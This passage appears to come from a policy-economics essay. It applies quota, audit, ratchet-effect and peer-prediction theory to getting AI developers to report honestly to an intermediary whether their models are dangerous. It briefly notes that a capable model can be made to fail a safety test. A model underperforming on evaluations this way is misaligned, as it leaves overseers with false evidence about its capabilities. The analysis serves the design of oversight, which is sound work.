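For a doctor who prescribes one of three medications to each of 200 patients, this gives 10%. For ten AI models of two types, it gives 16%, somewhat higher than the 11% calculated earlier. No other scheme without payments offers a better guarantee of this kind. The number of models is therefore a serious constraint. A developer releasing four major models a year would need 25 years to release 100 models.

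Using more categories can lead to more false reports. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected part of the original theorem for this reason. Suppose a quota for three models requires one report each of "harmless", "moderate" and "severe", but two of the models are harmless and the other is moderate. The developer could meet the quota with one lie by calling a harmless model severe. But if severe restrictions on a harmless model would be ruinous, the developer may prefer to call that model moderate and the moderate one severe, which makes two of the three reports false. With m types, each mismatch between the quota and the true types can cause up to m − 1 lies. The correction doesn't affect the case of two types, and the share of lies still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

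A wrong quota keeps causing errors however many models the developer reports on. If five of the ten models are dangerous and the quota remains three, the developer has to report two dangerous models as safe, even if it would prefer to be honest. With 1,000 models, it would have to do this about 200 times. Ball and Kattwinkel show that with two types, the share of wrong decisions in a long series equals the error in the quota. With three medications, underestimating the need for one of them by a percentage point leads to wrong prescriptions for less than 2% of patients. That is reassuring for common illnesses, which have decades of records, but a newly discovered AI capability has none.

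*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) offers a partial solution to the problem of unknown frequencies. The company using an AI system declares how often each situation will arise, and later pays a penalty based on what actually arose. The penalty uses a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is lowest when the declaration is truthful.

In the running example, suppose half the models are dangerous and the developer declares a share of 0.5 − x. It saves 6x per model in delays, but its expected penalty rises by 2λx², where λ is the size of the penalty. Its best choice is x = 1.5/λ, so it declares 0.4 if λ is 15 and 0.49 if λ is 150. The penalty limits the dishonesty but doesn't eliminate it, and it works only if someone eventually finds out which models were dangerous and the developer can be made to pay.

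### Choosing the models, and combining quotas with audits

The theorem treats the ten models as given, but developers decide which models to build and submit. A developer facing a quota of three could train three worthless models, lose almost nothing by reporting them as "above", and report everything else as "below". Instructors grading on a curve have less room to do this, because they usually can't add fictitious students to a class. To stop developers from doing it, the intermediary would need a rule about which models count, such as those trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

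Optional participation creates a similar opportunity to lie. Jackson and Sonnenschein allow parties to leave after seeing the outcome, but only by leaving the whole scheme. If a developer could withdraw individual models, it could lie about some of them and then withdraw those for which the lie turned out badly.

An intermediary may also not know whether the developer loses 6 or 12 from a delay. A quota can still help if the developer has to supply test results as well as claims. In *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023), the recipient (here, the intermediary) fixes in advance how often it will make each decision, then uses the evidence to choose which cases get which decision. Such rules remain optimal even when the recipient doesn't know what the sender (the developer) wants or which tests it could run. The developer can't reduce the number of delays by choosing convenient tests. If it runs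 uninformative ones, the intermediary has to guess which models to delay, but it won't be steered towards delaying the safe ones. This depends on the results being genuine, which is a strong assumption when a developer can make a capable model fail a test.

Audits can help when the developer would rather delay a safe model than a dangerous one. Suppose the developer loses 12 by delaying a dangerous model, audits detect half of false reports, and a developer caught lying suffers both the delay and a fine of 16, for a total loss of 28. Without a quota, each lie saves the developer 12, so the intermediary must catch 12/28 of lies to deter them, which requires auditing six of every seven "below" reports. Under the quota, each lie saves only 2, because the developer must delay a safe model instead. One random audit among the seven "below" reports catches any given lie with probability 1/14, so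 the expected penalty is 28/14 = 2, which is just enough. If the intermediary knows the frequency of dangerous models, the quota therefore lets it audit one of every seven "below" reports instead of six.

*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) uses the same combination across many parties reporting at once. The mechanism's designer knows how many parties belong at each level of competence and can verify reports when the totals don't match. In the only equilibrium, everyone tells the truth and no reports need to be verified. But with a handful of AI developers, nobody is likely to know the correct totals so exactly.

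### Reports spread over many rounds

Developers finish their models one at a time, so the quota has to apply over time. Suppose the developer has already said "above" about three of its first six models. It must then say "below" about the last four, even if they are dangerous, and each has a 0.3 probability of being dangerous. A recipient that delays any model whose probability is above 0.2 would want to delay all four. If the developer expects that, its admissions no longer protect its other models, and it has little reason to make them honestly. The recipient must therefore commit to following the reports even when they are no longer informative.

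The prospect of future dealings can sometimes replace this commitment. *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2010) studies an informed sender and a receiver who interact repeatedly while the true state changes. In their model, either every equilibrium is uninformative, or a slight change to the game allows all equilibrium payoffs to be achieved with the sender telling the truth in most rounds. In a 2012 version, Renault and colleagues show that for very patient players the achievable payoffs depend only on how often each state occurs in the long run. These payoffs must leave the receiver at least as well off as it could be on its own and give the sender no incentive to misreport.

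*Repeated delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2020) examines a relationship between less patient parties, in which a principal relies on a biased agent to assess projects. The principal rewards restraint by allowing the agent some bad projects later, but can't credibly promise such rewards indefinitely. The best equilibria work like a budget with two regimes. The regulator's equivalent would be to treat later models leniently in return for admissions now, and developers would have to doubt any promise of indefinite leniency.

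Time also affects which model the developer names. The discount factor is the weight a party gives to a gain or loss one round later compared with the same amount now. With a factor of 0.9, if the developer will lose 10 by delaying a safe model five rounds from now, that loss is equivalent to 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9 today. The developer would lose 6 by delaying a dangerous model today, so under an ordinary quota it would pass the dangerous model and delay a safe one later.

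In *Discounted quotas*, Frankel (2016) removes this incentive by discounting the quota as well. A report made five rounds later fills only 0.59 of a place, so a developer gains nothing by postponing an admission. Frankel finds that menus of such quotas are optimal in a repeated contracting problem. According to Ball and Kattwinkel, his exact result assumes independent draws, available payments, and an agent whose preferences don't depend on the state. A developer that loses 10 from either delay meets the last condition, but under a quota it does equally well by lying or telling the truth.

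With several developers, one can exploit fixed reporting frequencies by timing its reports. *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information* (Escobar and Toikka, 2013) shows this with two firms that report their costs each period, where the firm reporting the lower cost makes the sale. In an illustrative case, firm 1's cost is 1 or 3, firm 2's cost is 2 or 4, and the price is 10. Each cost has a 0.9 probability of staying the same in the next period. If both firms are honest, firm 2 sells a quarter of the time at a profit of 8, which averages 2 per period. If firm 2 instead ignores its own cost and reports 2 whenever firm 1 reported 3 in the previous period, and 4 otherwise, it still reports each cost half the time, as the quota requires. But it now sells 45% of the time at an average profit of 7 per sale, or 3.15 per period.

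The solution is a statistical test of how often each firm gives each report, both overall and after every combination of previous reports. If a firm fails, the scheme replaces its later reports with random ones drawn from the known cost process. If the players are patient enough and the facts keep changing, this can achieve nearly any efficient outcome that is better for everyone than punishment. An intermediary for AI developers could make this kind of manipulation harder by keeping each developer's reports from the others, although it may not be able to hide a delayed release. The test also requires the intermediary to know how likely a dangerous model is to follow a safe one, which a plain quota does not.

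### Expulsion in place of a fine

Future dealings can also replace the fine in an audit scheme. If the delay cost is 10 and the intermediary catches one lie in five, the fine has to be 40. A voluntary body may have no power to collect that fine, but it can expel a developer it catches lying.

Let membership be worth v per round, starting from the next round, with a discount factor of 0.9. The total value of future membership is 0.9v + 0.81v + 0.729v and so on, which adds up to 9v. A caught liar suffers the delay and loses that amount, so honesty pays if

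0.2 × (10 + 9v) ≥ 10, or v ≥ 40/9 ≈ 4.4

The result depends heavily on how much the developer cares about the future.

| Discount factor | Value of membership needed per round |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 40 |

The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship ends. If a developer has a factor of 0.95 from impatience alone and sees a 5% chance each round that the scheme will close, its effective factor is about 0.9.

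The figure of 4.4 is the net value of membership. If developers outside the scheme avoid delays altogether, an honest member with a 0.3 chance of a dangerous model loses 3 per round by belonging, so the benefits must be worth 7.4 to leave a net 4.4. If a caught liar can also resign immediately and release its model, expulsion is the only penalty, and the net value must be at least 50/9, or about 5.6.

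Permanent expulsion is a severe penalty when audits can be wrong. Suppose the intermediary audits 40% of "below" reports and wrongly finds an honest developer guilty of lying in 5% of those audits. Over ten rounds, it would expel about 13% of honest developers. A shorter exclusion does less harm to honest developers but also deters lying less. To deter lying, membership would need to be worth 6.8 per round if liars were excluded for ten rounds, and 10.9 if excluded for five.

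Expulsion also hurts the members who remain, because they lose the expelled developer's information, so they may be tempted to let it back in. Escobar and Toikka address a similar problem by rewarding whoever carries out the punishment. In their pricing example, the wronged firm punishes its rival by charging a very low price for a while, then recovers its losses by making a larger share of the sales than before.

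A known end date weakens the threat of expulsion long before it arrives. If membership is worth 8 in every round, expulsion deters lying only while at least eight rounds remain after the current one. If membership is worth 4.4 per round, any known end date makes lying worthwhile from the start. The problem is worse if the value of membership comes from other developers' honest reports. Nobody has a reason to be honest in the final round, so membership in that round is worthless, and losing it is no penalty for lying in the round before. The same reasoning then applies to every earlier round. An uncertain end is less damaging because the developer always has some future membership to lose.

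Even a long relationship may not keep a developer honest about a single very valuable model. If the developer would lose D by delaying a model, honesty requires 9v to be at least 4D, where v is the value of membership per round. Membership must therefore be worth about 4.4 per round when D is 10 and about 44 when D is 100. A very valuable model may also reduce the value of membership, if the developer expects to be so far ahead after releasing it that it no longer needs its rivals' information. If future membership is worth 40 and the developer would lose 100 from the delay, the intermediary has to catch 100/140, or 71%, of lies, which is impossible with audits that detect only half of them.

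## Why developers hold back when answers shape later demands

Many private facts stay true from one model to the next. A research method that made one model dangerous will probably make its successor dangerous too, and a developer with a year's lead today will still have most of it in three months. The developer knows before answering that a regulator can use one honest answer for years.

### Using a secret gives it away

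The theory of this problem began with arms control. Between 1965 and 1968, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns studied gradual disarmament under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Neither side could be sure what an agreement was worth to it, and each had to learn from what the other did. Their reports were later collected in a book. In a review of it, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, Sorin recalls that the reports were hard to get, although other researchers kept citing them.

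In the basic model, two players repeatedly play the same game, and what one wins the other loses. One player knows which of several possible games it is. The other has only a prior, but sees every move. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, an encyclopedia entry (Renault 2018), gives a small example that can be retold with data centres. Each month a developer runs a secret project at centre A or centre B, and only the developer knows which centre has the equipment the project needs. An inspector, who thinks each centre is equally likely to have it, can visit one centre a month. The developer gains 1 if it works at the equipped centre while the inspector is at the other, and nothing otherwise.

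If the developer goes straight to the right centre, the inspector has to guess in the first month, so the developer expects to gain 0.5. The inspector then sees where it went and visits that centre every month, so the developer gains nothing more. If the developer instead ignores what it knows and picks a centre at random each month, it is in the right place half the time and escapes the inspector half the time, so it gains 0.25 a month on average, indefinitely. By the third month, its expected total is 0.75, more than the 0.5 it would get by using what it knows. Renault calls this the dilemma of the informed player, who can't use information without revealing it.

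Hiding everything isn't always best. In another of Renault's examples, the informed player loses nothing by revealing the truth at once. In a third, it does best by revealing part of it. That game has two possible states, a and b, which are equally likely. The informed player's payoff per round, if it acts without regard to what it knows, depends on what the other player believes:

| Other player's probability of state a | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
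|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed player's payoff per round | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Full revelation moves the belief to 0 or 1 and earns nothing. Total secrecy leaves it at 1/2 and earns nothing either. But the informed player can pick one of its two moves, Top or Bottom, by a weighted lottery at the start and then repeat it. It picks Top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b. After seeing Top, the other player puts the probability of a at

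(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75

and after seeing Bottom, at 0.25. Either belief earns the informed player 1 per round.

The informed player can bring about any spread of beliefs in this way, as long as they average out to the prior. We can find the best spread by graphing the payoff against the belief and stretching a string tightly over the top of the graph. At a belief of 1/2 the graph is at 0, but the string, which runs between the two peaks, is at 1. Mathematicians call the string's line the concavification of the graph. Aumann and Maschler proved that its height at the prior is the average payoff the informed player can secure in a very long game. The player gains by revealing something if the string lies above the graph at the prior, and otherwise can do no better than keep quiet.

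The theorem requires a common prior and directly opposed interests, but a developer and a regulator share some interests, since both would lose from a catastrophe. Even so, Sorin notes that the work on partly shared interests found cases where private information, distrust and the possibility of cheating prevented cooperation in equilibrium, though it would have been better for both players. The theory is less useful when both players have secrets, as rival developers do. The endless game may then have no single value that both sides can secure, even if their interests are directly opposed.

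### The ratchet effect

Economists met the same problem in centrally planned economies. A planner who saw a factory do well would raise its target, so managers produced less than they could. This is known as the ratchet effect. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) analysed it in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, for a planner who cannot commit to a rule for revising the terms. The effect also occurs outside planned economies. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* cites workplace studies from 1931 onwards in which workers held down their output, and mentions salespeople whose quotas depend on their past sales.

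In the model of Freixas and colleagues, a firm has high or low productivity and deals with a planner twice. A productive firm earns more the more strongly the planner believes it is unproductive, so it gains by appearing less productive than it is. The planner can sometimes still learn the firm's true productivity, but may have to offer terms in the first period that it would not offer if only that period mattered.

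In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1985) reached a harsher result for a regulator and a firm whose efficiency can lie anywhere in a range. No first-period scheme, however generous, leads every type of firm to reveal its efficiency. A firm that reveals its exact efficiency will face second-period terms that leave it no profit. If it pretends to be slightly less efficient, it loses almost nothing in the first period and keeps a real profit in the second.

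If the regulator counters this temptation by offering a large upfront payment for admitting to high efficiency, a slightly less efficient firm could claim the payment and quit before the demanding terms take effect. A developer that can leave a voluntary scheme has the same option, so a reward for admitting to a dangerous method could attract false admissions from developers who plan to leave before facing the consequences.

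Laffont and Tirole also show that a regulator that could bind itself would offer the same terms in both periods and ignore what it learned in the first. They doubt that such a promise is credible, because one administration can't bind the next, and contracts can't describe new technologies in advance. Both reasons apply to AI, where governments are still writing the rules. A weaker promise can be enough, however. Laffont and Tirole cite Baron and Besanko's finding that firms can reveal their private information in the first period if the regulator has to treat them "fairly" in the second and the firms have to stay.

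Patience made honesty easier when the penalty was expulsion, but it can make the ratchet effect worse. Gerardi and Maestri's *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect* studies an employer who can offer only short-term contracts to a worker of unknown productivity. When both are extremely patient and the worker is unlikely to be productive, the employer offers the same contract to every type of worker and never learns how productive the worker is. The more a worker or developer cares about the future, the more it has to lose from an answer that shapes later demands.

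### What a later burden does to an audit

In the running example, a developer with a dangerous model lost 10 from a delay, a caught liar also paid a fine of 40, and the intermediary had to catch one lie in five. Now suppose the danger comes from a research method that the developer will use again. If the recipient, here called the rule-maker, learns about the method, it will impose a further burden next round, such as outside testing, that costs the developer 20 in today's terms.

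If the intermediary passes everything on, an honest admission now costs 10 + 20 = 30. A liar who gets caught loses 10 + 40 + 20 = 70, since the rule-maker learns about the method anyway. A liar who escapes loses nothing. With *a* as the audit rate and *d* as the detection rate, as before, honesty pays when

70 × *a* × *d* ≥ 30, or *a* × *d* ≥ 30/70 = 0.43

The required share has more than doubled because liars who escape detection avoid the later burden, even though honest developers and caught liars both bear it.

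| Later burden | Share of lies it must catch | Audit rate if audits detect half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 33% | 67% |
| 20 | 43% | 86% |
| 30 | 50% | 100% |
| 50 | 60% | impossible |

With a later burden of 20, the intermediary would have to raise the fine from 40 to 120 to keep the catch rate at one in five. A voluntary scheme probably could not collect that much.

### Passing on one admission in five

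The intermediary could instead stop some of the admissions from reaching the rule-maker. Suppose it still catches one lie in five and always reports the liars it catches, who then bear the later burden. It passes on only a share *h* of honest admissions, chosen by lottery. An honest admission now costs 10 + 20*h* on average, and a lie costs 0.2 × 70 = 14. The truth is at least as good as a lie when

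10 + 20*h* ≤ 14, or *h* ≤ 0.2

So honest admissions may reach the rule-maker at most one time in five. This limit equals the catch rate because catching one lie in five was just enough to deter lying before the later burden existed. That catch rate is still enough only if honest developers face the burden no more often than liars do.

For 100 developers, of which 30 have dangerous models, three ways of running the scheme compare as follows:

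| | Audit 40%, pass on everything | Audit 86%, pass on everything | Audit 40%, pass on one admission in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that lie | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Audits | 40 | 60 | 28 |
| Dangerous models delayed | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| Dangerous developers the rule-maker can identify | 6 | 30 | 6 |

Compared with the first column, the rule-maker loses nothing when the intermediary withholds information. It can identify six developers either way, and the intermediary delays 24 additional dangerous models with fewer audits. Compared with the second column, 24 of the 30 dangerous developers escape the later burden, because the intermediary knows about them but the rule-maker doesn't. If compulsory outside testing would prevent more harm than a delay does, it may be better to pay for the extra audits.

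The lottery must exclude developers caught lying. If the intermediary hid them as often as it hid honest developers, a liar would expect to lose only 0.2 × (50 + 20*h*) = 10 + 4*h*, which is less than 10 + 20*h* unless *h* is zero, meaning the intermediary passes on nothing. An intermediary that promises confidentiality to everyone, including those it catches cheating, therefore cannot inform the rule-maker.

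The rule-maker also has to leave developers alone when it hears nothing about them. Of the 94 such developers, 24 have dangerous models, so the probability of danger is 24/94, or about 0.26. A rule-maker that imposes the burden whenever that probability is above 0.2 would impose it on all 94, including the 70 whose models are harmless.

The delay itself may also suggest that the model is dangerous. If a fifth of harmless models, 14 of the 70, are also delayed for ordinary reasons, then a late model that the rule-maker has heard nothing about is dangerous with probability 24/38, or 63%. The scheme works best for models whose planned release dates are still private, because outsiders can't tell when those models are late.

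An embargo could replace the lottery. The intermediary would pass on every honest admission, but only after a delay long enough that the later burden mattered little to the developer. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, a burden of 20 that is 16 rounds away counts as less than 4 today. At one model a year, the rule-maker would wait 16 years for accurate information, and the research methods it described would probably have been obsolete for a decade.

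### Why a rule-maker can gain by seeing less

*Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) gives an example in which the recipient would choose to have information withheld from it. A chief operations officer must decide whether to close a branch, which is viable with probability 2/3. Only the branch manager knows whether it is. He must decide whether to buy new equipment, and he would rather buy it only if the branch is viable, but he cares most about keeping the branch open. If the officer can see his decision, he makes the same one either way to hide whether the branch is viable. She learns nothing, so she keeps the branch open and is right two-thirds of the time.

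Now suppose a neutral middle manager sits between the branch manager and the officer and sees whether the branch manager invests. If he invests, the middle manager reports "fine". If he doesn't, the middle manager reports "bad" or "fine" with equal probability. To the branch manager, investing in a failing branch is worth 2, since the branch stays open. Not investing is worth 3 if the branch stays open and 1 if it closes, which also averages 2, so he is willing to be honest and not invest. The officer closes half of the failing branches and no viable ones, so she is right 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 of the time.

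Whitmeyer proves that when the recipient has only two possible actions and cares only about the true state and her own action, choosing what to see works as well as binding herself to a rule for how to act. She can arrange in advance to see less and then do whatever seems best to her, without promising to be lenient. The result assumes a common prior and a neutral go-between. It can't make plain talk credible between parties with opposed interests, since the manager in the example is honest only because he loses something from a wrong investment. In the running example, the audit creates that loss.

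Noise can also reduce the demand that follows an admission. *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (Bester and Strausz, 2003) gives an example in which an employer can promise a wage but not how fast it will later require a worker to work. The worker is equally likely to be more able or less able. When the worker reports directly to the employer, the employer's best profit is 27.5. A device that receives the report instead, and relabels "less able" as "more able" about one time in five, raises that profit to about 28.7. An employer who receives "more able" from the device is only 83% sure that it is true, and demands a speed of 13.3 rather than the 20 it would demand if certain, so the more able worker has less reason to hide his ability.

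The worker could randomize his own reports, and in the direct version the less able worker does. But he will choose at random only if he is indifferent between his possible reports, which limits how the employer can set the terms. With a device, the worker only has to prefer the lottery that follows an honest report to the one that follows a lie. *Mediation in Situations of Conflict and Limited Commitment* (Mitusch and Strausz, 2005) likewise finds that partial revelation works better through a mediator than through the informed party. In its model, the mediator helps only when a conflict of interest is possible but not too likely.

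*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) extends this reasoning to dealings over many rounds. The usual revelation principle fails there, because a designer free to set new terms each round will use what it learned. In Doval and Skreta's version, the informed party tells the truth to the mechanism, which then sets that round's terms and announces a probability. The designer learns only that probability. They prove that such schemes can reproduce every equilibrium outcome of more complicated ones.

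In the running example, the announced probability is 1 for six developers and about 0.26 for the other 94. These average to the prior of 0.3, just as the beliefs did in Aumann and Maschler's game. The scheme has to satisfy the usual conditions on honesty and participation, and the rule-maker must also want to do what the plan expects after hearing the probability. Doval and Skreta assume that the designer keeps its word within each round but not from one round to the next, and they mention other research in which the designer can break even the current round's rules.

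Secrecy can also help in the inspection game, where the auditor can't commit to auditing. In *Mediated Audits* (Pollrich, 2015), a firm reports its costs confidentially to a mediator, who assigns it a contract and recommends to the auditor whether to audit it. The mediator recommends audits for a mixture of firms chosen so that auditing is worthwhile, and the auditor follows the advice because it doesn't know what any of them reported. The method is worth using only if penalties are large enough, and it depends on the firm's report staying confidential.

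### Whether the intermediary can resist pressure

All these schemes assume that the intermediary can keep the answers to itself. In the running example, it holds the names of 24 dangerous developers, and the rule-maker knows this and wants them. Suppose developers think the intermediary will give in and hand over everything with probability *r*. An honest admission then reaches the rule-maker with probability *h* + (1 − *h*)*r*, which still can't exceed 0.2. If *r* is 0.1, the intermediary can choose to pass on at most one admission in nine, and if *r* is 0.2, it can't choose to pass on any. If *r* is 0.5, even an intermediary that never volunteers a name has to catch 29% of lies, which means auditing 57% of "below" reports if an audit detects a lie half the time. A leak would have the same effect as giving in.

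The condition depends on what developers believe about the intermediary, so a resolve to keep its promises is of little use if they can't see it. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) studies a principal who offers a contract and can later break it, facing a penalty whose size only the principal knows. For example, an agency might face a penalty for breaking its word to a supplier. If the supplier can't observe the size of the penalty, every agency ends up offering the terms that the agency with the mildest penalty would offer. If developers reason in the same way, an intermediary with strong but confidential legal protection will get no more honesty from them than one with the weakest protection they consider possible. To get more, it would have to publish the rules that bind it and the penalties for breaking them.

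A testing institute inside government is in a particularly weak position, because an administration can't bind the institute's future directors any more than it can bind its own successors. Having the intermediary make the promise instead of the rule-maker helps only if the intermediary has different incentives. In Melumad and Mookherjee's *Delegation as Commitment* (1989), for example, a government that can't commit to a policy for auditing taxpayers delegates the decision to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly visible totals. This works as well as full commitment would, and better than if the government kept the decision and tied itself to the same totals. An AI intermediary's budget could similarly depend on how many developers take part and how many audits it completes, but not on how many names it hands over. That would remove one motive for breaking the promise, although a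 court order or a new law could still compel the intermediary to do so.

The risk of losing future answers can also deter a rule-maker from exploiting past ones. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) studies a principal that deals with many agents. If the principal breaks its promise to agents who have already revealed their private information, later agents reveal nothing, and its fear of this makes the promise more believable. The deterrent is weaker with only a few frontier developers, because once most of them have answered, the rule-maker loses little by exploiting the answers it already has.

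An intermediary can also limit the damage by destroying its records. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody forces it to open its files, an answer kept for ten years has a 40% chance of being exposed. Keeping answers for only one year reduces that to 5%, which would let the intermediary voluntarily disclose about one admission in six. But it would have to ask the same questions again every year, and after an accident an investigator would have no record of what the developer had admitted.

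## What the intermediary must believe beforehand, and how rivals' reports can be cross-checked

The running example gives every developer a 0.3 probability of having a dangerous model, without explaining where that number comes from or whether developers accept it. Beliefs about this probability matter most when the intermediary deals with several developers. AI developers read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so one that finds its model is dangerous has reason to suspect that its rival's is too. If the intermediary knows how strongly each type of developer suspects its rival's model is dangerous, it can use one developer's report to test another's without auditing either.

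### Betting on a rival's report

Suppose two developers report to the same intermediary. In 1,000 such pairs, both models are above the danger threshold in 195 cases, exactly one is in 210, and neither is in 595. The prior for each model is still 0.3. But a developer that knows its own model is above the threshold assigns a probability of 195/300 = 0.65 to its rival's model being above it too, while a developer that knows its own model is below assigns 105/700 = 0.15.

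The intermediary attaches a bet to every report of "below". The developer wins 3 if its rival also reports "below" and loses 17 if its rival reports "above". If the rival is honest, the average value of the bet is

- for a developer with a harmless model: 0.85 × 3 − 0.15 × 17 = 0
- for a developer with a dangerous model: 0.35 × 3 − 0.65 × 17 = −10

A developer that lies about having a dangerous model saves 10 on the delay but loses 10 on the bet, so it no longer gains from lying. A slightly larger bet would make it strictly prefer to tell the truth. If everyone is honest, the bets cost nobody anything on average.

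The idea comes from auction theory. A bidder who values an object highly can usually keep some of that value, because he could bid as if he valued it less. Crémer and McLean (1985), in *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist*, gave conditions under which a seller can use links between buyers' private information to take the whole gain. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988), they worked out exactly when an auctioneer can use the right bets to earn as much as if she knew what every bidder would pay.

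Let p(r | t) be the probability that a developer of type t gives to its rival reporting r, and let z(r) be what the bet pays after that report. The bet for type t must satisfy

Σ p(r | t) z(r) = 0, and Σ p(r | t′) z(r) < 0 for every other type t′

where each sum runs over the rival's possible reports. Such a bet exists unless type t's probabilities are a weighted average of the other types' probabilities. With two types, the beliefs only have to differ. With three, there can be a problem. If developers of harmless, moderate and severe models give probabilities of 0.15, 0.4 and 0.65 to a rival reporting "above", any bet that is fair at 0.4 favours developers at one end or the other. Letting the rival report three grades instead of two usually solves this.

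### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, adapted the idea to reviews of products, papers and grant proposals, where nobody may ever learn the true quality. They call their method peer prediction. Each rater reports what she observed, and a central body calculates what that report implies about another rater's report. It then pays her

α × R(aⱼ | aᵢ) + k

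where aᵢ is her report, aⱼ is the other rater's report, and R is a proper scoring rule, which on average rewards honesty most. The central body chooses α to make the reward large enough and k to make participation worthwhile.

Simply rewarding agreement between reports would not work. In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Users have a good experience 85% of the time if it is good and 45% of the time if it is bad. A user who has had a bad experience still expects another user to report a good one with probability 0.54, so a reward for agreement would lead her to falsely report a good experience. Under a logarithmic score instead, she expects −0.69 from an honest report and −0.75 from a false one, so she does better by being honest.

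In the running example, the intermediary can use the quadratic score 1 − (outcome − prediction)², where the outcome is 1 if the rival reports "above" and 0 otherwise. The intermediary treats a developer's report of "above" as a prediction of 0.65 and a report of "below" as a prediction of 0.15. A developer with a dangerous model expects a score of 0.7725 if it is honest and 0.5225 if it lies, a difference of 0.25. To offset a delay that costs 10, the intermediary has to multiply the score by 40.

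The gain from honesty is the square of the gap between the two beliefs, so it shrinks quickly as the beliefs get closer. All the rows below are consistent with a prior of 0.3.

| Probability an "above" developer gives to its rival being above | Probability a "below" developer gives | Gain from truth | Scale needed | Equivalent bet on "below": win / lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 40 | 3 / 17 |
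| 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 111 | 7 / 26 |
| 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 27 / 73 |
| 0.307 | 0.297 | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 297 / 703 |

The scale exaggerates the sums at risk, because the developer would receive much of each payment whatever it reported, and the intermediary can subtract that part. Even so, the fair bet in the last row puts 703 at risk to prevent a lie worth 10.

If developers report one after another, there is no later report to check the last one against. The last developer then has no incentive to be honest, which removes the incentive for the developer before it, and so on back to the first, as in a scheme with a known end date. Miller and colleagues solve this by checking the last few raters against each other in a ring and keeping their reports secret until all are in. An AI intermediary would have to do the same. It would also have to consider when to pay, because a developer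 that wins 3 learns that its rival reported "below", which could affect how fast it decides to race.

Peer prediction was designed for raters who have all examined the same product, but two AI developers have each examined their own model. The link between their reports therefore depends on what the companies have in common. The method would be better suited to two outside teams testing the same model.

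### Large stakes and shared lies

With beliefs of 0.37 and 0.27, an honest developer with a harmless model has a 27% chance of losing 73. A small company may be unable to pay that, and a cautious one may refuse to take part. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2002) cites a result by Robert that full extraction fails if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk.

Miller and colleagues suggest paying in lottery tickets, so that a higher score gives a rater a better chance of winning a fixed prize, or averaging a rater's score over several other raters. Averaging removes the luck of being paired with one particular rival, but not the risk that most rivals have dangerous models.

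The intermediary can also avoid imposing losses by rewarding an admission when a rival's report supports it. Suppose it pays 15.4 to a developer that reports "above" when its rival does too. A developer with a dangerous model puts the chance of its rival reporting "above" at 0.65, so it expects to receive 10, which covers its delay. One with a harmless model puts that chance at 0.15, so it would expect only 2.3 from a false admission and would still suffer the delay. Nobody can lose money on this scheme, but the intermediary pays an average of 10 for each dangerous model. Two developers with harmless models could also both report "above" and collect 15.4 each, which is more than they lose from the delay.

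Collusion is just as easy under the original bet. If both developers always report "below", each wins 3 and neither suffers a delay. If both are honest, each loses an average of 3 to delays, so lying together is worth 6 more to each. They don't need a secret agreement, because a developer that expects its rival to report "below" regardless of the truth gains 3 by doing the same and loses 10 by admitting to a dangerous model. Honesty and this shared lie are both equilibria, but the developers prefer the lie. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude for higher payments.

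An independent source of facts can stop developers from lying together. Suppose the intermediary discovers the rival's true type half the time and uses it, instead of the rival's report, to settle the bet. If the intermediary raises the stakes to a win of 8.6 and a loss of 49, a developer with a dangerous model does no better by lying, even if its rival always reports "below". But an intermediary that can detect half of all lies by auditing the developer directly needs a fine of only 10. Cross-checking makes more sense when one audit can settle the bets of several other developers.

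### When beliefs do not reveal the type

Suppose one developer built a dangerous model with a published method, and another built one using a secret discovery. The first has good reason to think its rival's model is dangerous too. The second may put the probability that its rival's model is dangerous at only 0.15, just as a developer with a harmless model would. The secret discoverer and the developer with the harmless model would then expect the same return from any bet on the rival's report. If the bet is fair to the developer with the harmless model, the secret discoverer can lie without expecting to lose anything. The intermediary is therefore likely to miss the discoveries that outsiders know least about.

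In *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, Neeman (2004) identified the hidden assumption behind full extraction, that a party's beliefs about others uniquely determine its own preferences. Without this assumption, full extraction can fail even if the parties' private information is highly correlated. Neeman shows this using the example of a public good that people pay for voluntarily.

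Economists disagree about how often the assumption holds. Crémer and McLean's condition holds for almost all common priors if the number of types is fixed and finite. Heifetz and Neeman (2006) argue in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* that this depends on which priors one counts as possible. If mixtures of possible priors are also possible, and beliefs fail to determine preferences under at least one possible prior, full extraction is typically impossible. In reply, *Beliefs, Payoffs, Information* finds that the assumption typically holds when people form beliefs about enough different things and derive those beliefs from their information.

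This argument about what is typical is of little help to an AI intermediary. Beliefs of 0.307 and 0.297 satisfy the condition but require bets far too large to use. The intermediary needs beliefs that differ widely, and it needs to know what they are.

### When the parties start from different priors

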